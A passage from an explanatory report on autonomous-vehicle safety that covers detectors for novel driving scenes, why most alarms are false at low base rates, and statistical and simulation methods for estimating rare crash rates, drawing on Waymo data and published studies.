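| Stricter | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that threshold. The test also favors the method, because the researchers caused the failures by making the images gradually darker or foggier, which raises the reconstruction error. A monitor that only measured bad weather would have done fairly well. Stocco and Calzana acknowledge that the monitor may have been able to warn up to six seconds ahead partly because conditions worsened steadily.

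Reconstruction error can be high for an ordinary but complicated street, and De Vita and colleagues criticize methods based on it because they don't distinguish complexity from abnormality. In their comparison on Shifts, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder applied to vehicle paths had an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance.

Their alternative uses the recent past, which the vehicle has already recorded. It splits a road user's recorded history in half, feeds the first half to the existing predictor's scene encoder, and uses a newly trained decoder to forecast the second half. The novelty score is the length of the gradient of the forecast's loss with respect to the input of the decoder's last layer. It measures how strongly that input would have to change to fit what happened. The score reached an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. On Argoverse,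 the researchers withheld left turns, right turns or fast driving from training, and the score detected them with AUROCs of 70.3%, 71.3% and 79.2%.

That is a clear improvement but still a weak alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 71% means that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of familiar scenes catches only about 6% of unfamiliar ones. De Vita and colleagues' method also detected collisions one second ahead in a simulator, more reliably than other methods that learn without labels. A car at 40 miles per hour travels 18 metres in one second and cannot stop in that distance.

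Ranjbar and colleagues compare images by their content instead of rebuilding them. They train a network to recognise every training image as its own class, which tends to place similar images close together on the surface of a many-dimensional sphere. They then fit the spherical equivalent of a bell curve to these points and treat an image as novel if it has a low likelihood under that distribution. Novelty alone does not make a forecast wrong, but on real driving images the score also helped to predict how well another network would divide a scene into road, vehicles and other parts.

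A model can also fail in a scene that is not novel. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) separates external anomalies, such as unusual things in the environment, from internal ones, such as model failures. To find internal anomalies, Bogdoll looked for disagreements between two models that had learned the same perception task in different ways. The failures he found were mostly in situations that seemed normal, where a novelty score would give no warning.

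### Learning to predict failure

A developer can also train a second network to predict the first one's mistakes, instead of measuring novelty. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) divided about 150,000 Swiss driving sequences into three equal parts. They trained a driving model on the first part, trained a failure predictor on the model's errors in the second, and tested both on the third. They used separate data for the predictor because a model makes too few errors on its own training data. A failure meant that the model's steering or speed would differ from the human driver's by more than a set limit within the next two seconds.

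The researchers then used the failure predictor to hand the riskiest scenes to a human. With the loosest limits (10 degrees of steering-wheel angle and 5 km/h) and a human driving 10% of the time, this improved safety by 52.5% over handing control to the human at regular intervals. With the tightest limits (5 degrees and 2 km/h), the gain was 6.9%. If "safety" here means the amount of driving per failure, these handovers avoided about 41% of failures with the loose limits and 16% with the tight ones. The method also did better than dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its output varies.

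Handing over a tenth of all driving is far too much for a robotaxi. Many of the failures were also harmless, because the driving model did not have the route and often chose a different turn from the driver at a junction. A failure predictor learns only from failures in its training data, so it may miss the rarest causes for the same reason the driving model does.

### Flagging scenes with language models

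A language model can recognise an odd scene without examples of past failures, at least if it can describe what is odd. Waymo combined such a model with rules to find rare scenes for its benchmark. The miles that reviewers rejected amount to a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, much lower than SelfOracle's in bad weather. But nobody counted the rare scenes the search missed, and it ran on stored recordings, so it didn't have to answer within a second. Waymo also chose scenes because they were unusual, whether or not a motion predictor would have got them wrong.

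### Anticipating crashes from dashcam video

Crash anticipation models predict collisions directly, without measuring how unfamiliar the situation is. For each frame of dashcam video, a neural network estimates the probability of a crash within the next few seconds, and the system raises an alarm if that probability passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Researchers usually report the average time between the alarm and the crash, along with average precision, which combines the share of crashes caught with the share of alarms that were real.

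These scores depend heavily on the test clips. A typical test uses short clips, and crashes are far more common in them than on the road. A detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ten-second clips would look excellent in such a test, but it would raise 3.6 false alarms per hour of normal driving. If the normal clips show mostly quiet roads, the rate in busy traffic could be even higher.

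### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an event is present in 1 of every 10,000 time windows, and a detector catches 95% of events and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal windows. In a million windows, the detector catches 95 of the 100 events. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 normal windows, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106.

In general, with base rate b, detection rate t and false-alarm rate f,

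P(event | alarm) = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f).

The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Windows that contain an event | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of crash and normal clips corresponds to the top row. On 1,000 clips of each kind, the detector would raise 950 real alarms and 10 false ones, and its developers could truthfully report a precision of 99%. AUROC also hides the problem, because it does not depend on the base rate. SelfOracle had an AUROC of 0.92, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.32, and that measure does depend on the base rate.

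Even that test was favorable, because about 1 window in 17 led up to a failure. If only 1 window in 10,000 did, about 1 in 37 alarms at SelfOracle's stricter threshold would be real, assuming the false-alarm rate for familiar conditions. At the false-alarm rate for added weather and darkness, about 1 in 930 would be real.

The detector in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than its current rate, for half of its alarms to be real at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Requiring two detectors to agree could achieve this if their errors were independent. Together they would catch 90% of events with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and 47% of alarms would be real. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, since heavy rain or a crowded junction can trigger false alarms in both. Requiring an alarm to persist over several windows has the same limitation and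 also delays the warning.

### What the car should do when an alarm goes off

An alarm that is real 1 time in 106 can still be useful, because it raises the probability of the event from 0.01% to 0.9%, nearly a hundredfold. Whether the car should respond depends on how disruptive or dangerous the response is. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one event outweighs the disruption of 106 slowdowns. Sudden stops in a traffic lane would do more harm than good if more than 1 in 106 caused a crash as serious as the one being prevented, even if every real event would have ended in a crash and every stop prevented it.

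*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists harms from responses that were meant to be safe. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Some of these vehicles had immobilised themselves to avoid a risk. Nobody definitively linked these cases to an injury, but a blocked fire engine can endanger people far from the car. Needless "phantom" braking raises the risk of a crash for others on the road. In one case, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath.

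A graded response avoids some of this. The vehicle can slow down and leave a larger gap when an alarm is weak, and stop only when it is strong or lasting, preferably away from traffic and emergency vehicles. Zhou and colleagues' planner does something similar without a threshold, because it slows down only when the faster path would be dangerous under one of its forecasts.

The car can also ask a person for help. Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxis still need remote assistants except in tightly restricted conditions. He adds that an assistant may need tens of seconds or more to understand a scene, so remote help suits a car that has already stopped at a confusing work site much better than one approaching a pedestrian at speed. False alarms would also limit how many cars an assistant could serve. If a car checked its situation every three seconds and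 wrongly raised an alarm 1% of the time, it would raise 12 false alarms an hour. If each took 30 seconds to handle, ten cars' false alarms would take up all of an assistant's time. Koopman also warns that a power cut or similar event could make many cars ask for help at once.

### Features that the model does not register

All of this assumes that something in the detector responds to whatever makes the scene new. Koopman and Widen doubt that it always will, arguing that machine learning has a fundamental difficulty in recognising when it has met a safety-relevant feature that training did not capture. If too few people in the training data wear yellow, a model may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as somebody directing traffic, or even as a person. Koopman reports that his team found this type of failure in an early perception system.

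The objection is strongest against detectors that use the driving model's own internal representation. If the encoder turns a worker in yellow and a yellow sign into nearly the same list of numbers, no calculation on those numbers can separate them. The members of an ensemble may all fail to distinguish them too. A motion predictor that receives only boxes and headings has no information about clothing, so neither its probabilities nor a score based on its encoder can reflect the presence of a high-visibility vest.

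A monitor with its own view of the camera images, such as an autoencoder or the network of Ranjbar and colleagues, avoids this version of the problem. But it has to distinguish the unusual details that matter, which may occupy a tiny part of the image, from the many that don't. Some scenes also contain nothing unusual. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In the first case, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if she wants to, and then go. In the second, it must wait until the worker turns the sign. The person, pole and sign are all familiar, so a novelty score could easily be low for both scenes.

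The vehicle can also compare its recent forecasts with what road users have done since, which does not require it to recognise the feature. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research that uses generative models' predictions to measure how surprising road users' behaviour is in events recorded by Waymo vehicles. A simple measure of surprise is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what then happened. Many driving models minimise the same quantity in training. If the model gave a pedestrian a 0.01 probability of crossing rather than walking on, the score is 4.6 if the pedestrian crosses and 0.01 if not. The towed pickup in Phoenix might have produced high scores for as long as the car could see it move, whatever the reason for the wrong forecasts. But the measure works only after somebody has done something unexpected, and there are no earlier forecasts to check when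 a child runs out from behind a parked car.

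## How can the probability of a rare event be estimated from road data?

How much weight a planner should give an alarm depends on how often the event happens in traffic, and that rate is poorly known for the worst events. The simplest way to estimate it is to count events and divide by the miles driven. When there are too few events to count, statisticians can extrapolate from near misses. They can also estimate how often a vehicle will encounter something that does not appear in any recording.

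### Miles without an event

If an event happens at random λ times per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λn is ln 20, or about 3. After n miles without an event, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a fleet that has driven 3 million miles without hitting a cyclist probably hits fewer than one per million miles. This is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be a hundred times lower.

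Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

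That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate to within 20%, the fleet has to drive until about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, people have died. To show that its rate λ₁ is lower than the human rate λ₀, it needs about

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

miles. The 1.645 gives 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles.

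| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, including simulation. Their largest figures assume a small improvement over human drivers. A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human rate would need about 580 million miles for the same confidence and chance of success. This figure comes from an exact calculation because the formula above is unreliable for so few deaths. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73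 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

### What Waymo's mileage can settle

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the Waymo safety data page. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, about ten times as far as the hundred cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined.

Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. The last column below comes from multiplying out Waymo's published rates and reductions.

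| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |

Chance cannot explain differences of this size. Waymo could have missed a few crashes with a serious injury or death, because it marks a crash as "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time. But human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate would still be much lower even if it had missed several.

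The figures for single cities are weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles without one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles there, so Waymo's true rate could still be above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, where it had driven 67 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit is 0.045 and the human rate is 0.15, which is good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

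Splitting the data by type of crash has a similar effect. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. In head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, they had 9, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Common, minor events take the fewest miles to assess. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity collisions.

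Peer-reviewed studies of smaller mileages are consistent with the totals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two such studies by Kusano and colleagues. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than human drivers', and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* also reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries for the second study.

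Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

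### An independent count

In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded those that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened under manual control. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

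On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Deciding whether a crash is reportable is subjective, but police involvement was much more common in the crashes that the researchers had judged reportable, which suggests that they judged sensibly.

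Their estimates are much less certain for categories with few crashes. Waymo's rate for crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes. In later data, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than human drivers.

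The human benchmark is less certain than the confidence intervals imply. For San Francisco, Waymo gives human drivers 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. The finding that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers is secure because it holds on both benchmarks, but the size of the advantage is uncertain, at 90% on Waymo's benchmark and 76% on the other.

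Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a rate because they had no comparable mileage for Cruise.

### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. This is the case even though its 271.3 million miles are nearly the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock called for.

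Their figure applies only if nobody dies, but at least one person has died. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was then hit by another car whose driver fled. With one death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 4.74/n, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles to bring that limit below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

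The choice of benchmark also matters more for fatal crashes than for minor ones. Kalra and Paddock count deaths per vehicle mile on all roads, but a company counts how often its own vehicles are in fatal crashes. A two-car collision is one crash but involves two vehicles. Waymo notes that the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a company that compared how often its vehicles are in crashes with the number of crashes per mile would look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

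Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles of city driving, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash over the 50 million Waymo miles in that study, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's clean record up to 2024 therefore proved very little. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six. If Waymo's cars have been in one, the chance of a number that low at the human rate is about 2%. If they have been in two, the chance is 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

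The probability of a specific abnormal scenario is even harder to estimate. Nearly all the evidence above combines all kinds of crashes. To estimate how often a car hits a towed pickup or drives into floodwater, a researcher would have to count each kind of event separately, and would usually have one event or none to count.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record, offers a way to get from one to the other. Its main result is that, for a wide range of distributions, the values beyond a high enough threshold follow approximately the same family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution. For near misses, the method works like this:

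1. Record the shortest time to collision reached in each encounter.
2. Choose a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters that went below it.
3. For each of these, calculate how far below the threshold it went. Call this y. An encounter that stopped at 1.1 seconds has a y of 0.4, and contact means that y equals u.
4. Fit the curve P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where the scale σ sets how quickly closer calls become rarer and the shape ξ sets whether that decline speeds up or slows down. When ξ is 0, the curve becomes e^(−y/σ).
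5. Set y = u to get the probability that a near miss ends in a crash, and multiply it by the number of near misses per mile.

The estimated probability depends heavily on the shape parameter. The table illustrates this for 1,000 hypothetical near misses, with a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale parameter of 0.25 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Below 1 second | Below 0.5 seconds | Crashes | Crash probability per near miss |
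|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 107 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 135 | 18 | 2.5 | 0.0025 |
| +0.1 | 162 | 35 | 9 | 0.009 |

The three curves differ only modestly in the part of the range below 1 second where data is plentiful, but by a factor of almost 90 at contact. If the fleet had one near miss per 1,000 miles, the curves would give 0.1, 2.5 and 9 crashes per million miles. Human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so the fleet could be nearly 40 times safer or more than twice as dangerous. With a shape of −0.2, the fitted curve makes a crash impossible, because no encounter could get closer than 0.25 seconds.

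More near misses narrow the confidence interval for the crash probability. If the true shape is 0, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.0007 to 0.009 with 400 near misses, and 0.0019 to 0.0032 with 10,000. A large fleet can collect that many. Counting milder encounters as near misses also enlarges the sample, but the theory holds only for extreme values, and ordinary close following at 3 seconds may follow quite different patterns from a real emergency. Analysts usually try several thresholds for what counts as a near miss and look for a range in which the estimated shape stays the same.

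A bigger data set does not help if crashes arise differently from near misses. Most near misses end well because somebody reacted, but in many crashes nobody did. Suppose the shape parameter is −0.1, so the curve predicts a crash in one of every 10,000 dangerous encounters. If a distracted driver crashes without braking in one of every 500, those crashes alone raise the crash probability to about 0.002, twenty times the predicted value.

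The same thing can happen with software. A planner that works as intended brakes early enough to keep a minimum margin, so its near misses may suggest that contact almost never happens. The cars that hit the towed pickup in Phoenix had predicted its path incorrectly, and a record of well-handled encounters would contain little sign of that fault.

Researchers can test the method by predicting crashes from near misses and then counting the crashes. A fleet with one near miss per 1,000 miles would have 50,000 near misses in 50 million miles, for which the three shapes predict about 5, 124 and 455 crashes. Chance alone would move a count of 64, like the one by Teoh and colleagues, only to between about 49 and 82, so a count of that size would easily distinguish the three shapes. But where crashes are common enough for this test, researchers can estimate their rate by counting and hardly need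 the near misses. The method would be most useful for deaths, but testing it on them would be nearly as slow as estimating their rate by counting. Predicting deaths also requires the probability that contact kills somebody, and time to collision contains no information about speed at impact.

### Kinds of event that nobody has recorded

Both counting and extrapolation need a defined event. Some of the risk comes from events that nobody has thought to define, but road data can still be used to estimate how common they are. Alan Turing developed the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

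The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is

N₁ / N,

where N is the number of events recorded so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. To see why it works, take one event out of the record and ask whether the others include anything of the same kind. They do not if its kind appears only once. This happens for N₁ of the N events, so a share N₁/N of them would have been new to somebody who had seen all the rest.

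If a developer has logged 10,000 abnormal events and 600 kinds appear only once, the probability that the next event is of a new kind is about 600/10,000, or 6%. Waymo's search for unusual scenes kept about 0.03% of the miles and found roughly one scene every 430 miles. If abnormal events occurred at that rate, each car would meet a new kind about every 7,200 miles, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet more than 500 in that time.

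The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of event. If the developer logs "animal on the road", a llama adds no new kind, but if the log has separate entries for each species, time of day and type of road, almost every event is the first of its kind. The most useful division would group events that need the same response from the car, but the developer can only guess in advance which events those are. Repeated failures also distort the count. When seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on the same day, that kind of event was counted seven times. Bursts like this reduce the number of kinds seen only once, which makes the record look more complete than it is.

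The estimate also does not measure danger. Most new kinds of event may be harmless, such as a carnival float moving at walking pace. The log contains only events that a person or program noticed.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman argues that there may be far too many problems to fix each one as it appears. He compares training data with a record of a million Powerball tickets. The odds of the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the record almost certainly doesn't contain a grand-prize winner, even though that outcome matters most to the players. Severe crashes are rare in the same way, and Koopman thinks they have so many different causes that, although each is very unlikely, their combined risk is too large to ignore.

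The number of causes matters even when the total rate is the same. Imagine two worlds in which a car meets an abnormal event every 1,000 miles. In one, there are 1,000 kinds of event and each happens once per million miles. In the other, there are a million kinds and each happens once per billion miles. If engineers fix every kind perfectly after its first appearance, the share of events that still take the car by surprise is as follows:

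| Miles driven | 1,000 kinds | 1 million kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | less than 0.01% | 99% |
| 271 million | practically none | 76% |

In the second world, all of Waymo's driving would have removed only a quarter of the surprises. We could use Good–Turing estimation to distinguish the two worlds early. After a million miles, each record would contain about 1,000 events. About 370 of these would be the only one of their kind in the first world, compared with nearly all of them in the second. Real traffic is presumably somewhere in between, with a few common kinds of event and many rare ones. With the heavier of the two Zipf tails described earlier, ten times as much driving would cut the share of new kinds by only 37%.

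Liu and Feng disagree with this emphasis, arguing that the main difficulty is how rare dangerous situations are among the huge number of possible ones, and that a long-tailed distribution is not essential to the problem. They are right about training a model on one known hazard, because a one-in-a-million event is equally hard to learn from whether there are ten other rare events or ten million. Koopman has the better argument about estimating what remains unseen, since the two worlds in the table have the same rate of abnormal events but very different futures.

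Waymo's crash record is the best evidence against the more alarming version of Koopman's view. Waymo points out that at its scale its cars regularly meet many challenging situations, and that its crash rate would be higher if they could not handle them. The crash total also includes any harm from new kinds of event. With about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the rate from all causes is about 0.03 per million miles, or a seventh of the human rate. So even if there are many kinds of surprise, they have seldom led to a serious injury on the roads where Waymo has driven. Slowing down, stopping and calling a remote assistant may be adequate responses to most of them.

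Road data may not yet include surprises that are both very rare and very severe. An event that kills several people once in a billion miles would probably not have happened yet, but a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter it about once every five years. Koopman expects more trouble as fleets grow because having more cars in more cities increases exposure.

He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and he holds that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. This makes part of his argument hard to test, because evidence about mistakes cannot show whether edge cases cause most of them. Counts of new kinds of event over time could show whether the tail is as heavy as he fears, but companies do not publish these counts.

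### Does the future resemble the record?

The rule of three, extreme value theory and Good–Turing estimation all assume that future driving follows the same distribution as the recorded data. This assumption is less likely to hold for an autonomous fleet than for human drivers, whose behavior changes slowly.

Driving software can change overnight, but Waymo's figures pool all its driverless miles across many releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. Recent software counts for more in the pooled figures, since the fleet drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. Even so, a bad release can have little effect on the average. Suppose a fleet has 0.01 serious crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and a new release then raises the rate tenfold. After another 10 million miles, the expected average is 0.013, which still rounds to 0.01.

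Judging each release on its own miles takes time. At 4 million miles a week, a new release would need about four weeks without a serious crash before the rule of three put its crash rate below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. For fatal crashes, where the human rate is 2.2 per 100 million miles, it would need about 34 weeks. The release that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses was in use for only about 12 weeks before a fix arrived. Waymo says that it approves releases through a separate process of tests and safety arguments, and uses crash data to check that process afterwards. This is reasonable, but it means that confidence in a new release comes mostly from the tests and only indirectly from the miles driven.

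Roads, drivers and local habits differ between cities. Koopman's examples include chairs that residents use to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic as the light goes green. Waymo's experience so far is encouraging. Injury crash rates for human drivers range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates in its five areas range only from 0.52 to 0.86. But five areas are a small sample, and Waymo chose them. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations.

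Insurers have a standard way of dealing with this, called credibility weighting, in which the estimate for a new city is

Z × (rate in the new city) + (1 − Z) × (rate elsewhere), with Z = m/(m + k).

Here m is the mileage in the new city, and k is larger when cities are more alike. If k is 20 million miles, the city's own record gets 20% of the weight after 5 million miles and half after 20 million. Combining the two sources this way is better than ignoring either, and it stops a company from claiming a perfect record after a few weeks without an event. The value of k has to come from the differences between the cities where the fleet already drives. If the next city differs from all of them in some important way, the formula will give the old data too much weight.

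Near-miss curves and counts of new kinds of event have the same problem. A planner that leaves larger gaps will have fewer near misses, and the curve fitted to the earlier ones may no longer fit those that remain. A Good–Turing estimate from Phoenix data gives the chance of meeting a new kind of event in Phoenix, and it will be too low for the first day in another city.

Road data set no upper limit on the crash rate in conditions they don't include. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars later drove into closed lanes. Waymo also says that the cities it serves have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human benchmark includes any. With n close to zero, the rule of three allows almost any crash rate in snow. The 271 million miles on dry or wet roads don't lower that limit unless somebody can show that the car drives in much the same way on snow.

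## How can simulation estimate probabilities too small to observe?

Records of miles driven and near misses barely measure the rarest events. In a simulator, developers can test driving software in millions of encounters of their choosing without endangering anybody. They can run dangerous encounters more often than they occur on the road and correct for this afterwards, which has cut the number of runs needed by factors ranging from 2 to more than 100,000. But the estimate still depends on a model of how other people drive, and several of these methods can produce a crash probability that is far too low even when its margin of error is small.

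### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws traffic situations at random in their natural proportions, runs the vehicle through each one and counts the crashes. If a run ends in a crash with probability p, the share of crashes among n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative error ε, and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p) / (p ε²).

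To measure a crash probability of 0.001 with a relative error of 1%, a developer needs about 10 million simulation runs. When the probability is small, a relative error of ε requires enough runs to produce about 1/ε² crashes, which is 10,000 for an error of 1% and 100 for an error of 10%. A crash that happens once in 10 million encounters therefore takes a billion runs to measure within 10%, or about 32 years on one processor at one second per run.

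### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often and counts each one for less. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Let C(x) be 1 if the vehicle crashes in x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p = Σ C(x) f(x) = Σ C(x) · [f(x)/q(x)] · q(x).

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from q, so a developer can estimate p by drawing situations from q, weighting each crash by f(x)/q(x), and averaging over all the draws. If the simulator makes drivers cut in 100 times as often as they really do, each crash after a cut-in counts as a hundredth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every situation in which the vehicle could crash.

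A bell curve shows how much this can save. A standard normal variable, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 5 with a probability of about 2.9 in 10 million. Plain sampling needs some 350 million draws to estimate this within 10%. Suppose we draw instead from a bell curve centred on 5, so that half the draws exceed 5. The weight of a draw at x is e^(12.5 − 5x), which is 0.0000037 at x = 5 and about 150 times smaller at x = 6. The number of draws needed is

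n = (E[Z²]/p² − 1) / ε²,

where Z is the weight of a draw above 5 and zero for any other draw. A formula by Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, gives E[Z²] = e²⁵ · P(X > 10), or 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing by p² gives 6.7, so an error of 10% takes about 570 draws.

Moving the sampler further out makes it less efficient. With a bell curve centred on 10, nearly every draw exceeds 5, but reaching the same precision takes about 120 million draws. Most of the probability we want to measure lies just above 5, where this sampler rarely draws, and a draw there has about 5 × 10²¹ times the weight of a draw at 10. Similarly, a simulator that produces only extreme crashes can be nearly as uninformative about the probability of a crash as one that produces hardly any crashes.

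The ideal sampler would draw only crashes, in proportion to how often they really happen. Every weight would then equal the crash probability p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Building this sampler requires already knowing p, so practical methods approximate it.

### Searching for dangerous situations

The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal sampler in stages:

1. Run a batch of situations from ordinary traffic.
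2. Rank the runs by danger, for example by the shortest time to collision, and keep the worst few per cent.
3. Shift the sampler towards the runs it has kept. Each counts in proportion to its weight, so plausible situations have more influence than far-fetched ones.
4. Repeat until the runs kept are as dangerous as the event of interest.
5. Draw a new batch from the final sampler and compute the weighted estimate.

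In the bell-curve example, keeping the top tenth of draws moves the centre from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, 4.8 and finally 5.2. The method is named after the quantity that each shift minimises, which measures how far the sampler's distribution is from the ideal one.

Multilevel splitting needs no weights. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones:

P(crash) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(crash | last level).

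Simulation can estimate a very small crash probability by splitting the approach to a crash into levels, such as times to collision below 3, 2 and 1 seconds. The method takes the runs that reached one level, makes small random changes to them, keeps the changed versions that still reach that level, and counts how many of those reach the next. The fractions are then multiplied, so a probability of one in a million can be estimated in six steps of one in ten. If the runs at each level were independent, about 32,000 runs in total would give an error of 10%, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice, many runs are changed versions of the same few earlier runs and resemble each other, so the method needs more than 32,000.

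### Lane changes and a learned highway

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) is an early driving application. It uses about 174,000 recorded lane changes in which a slower car moved in front of a faster one. It describes each by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap it left and the time to collision. The simulated test car had adaptive cruise control and an approximate model of a 2011 Volvo's emergency braking.

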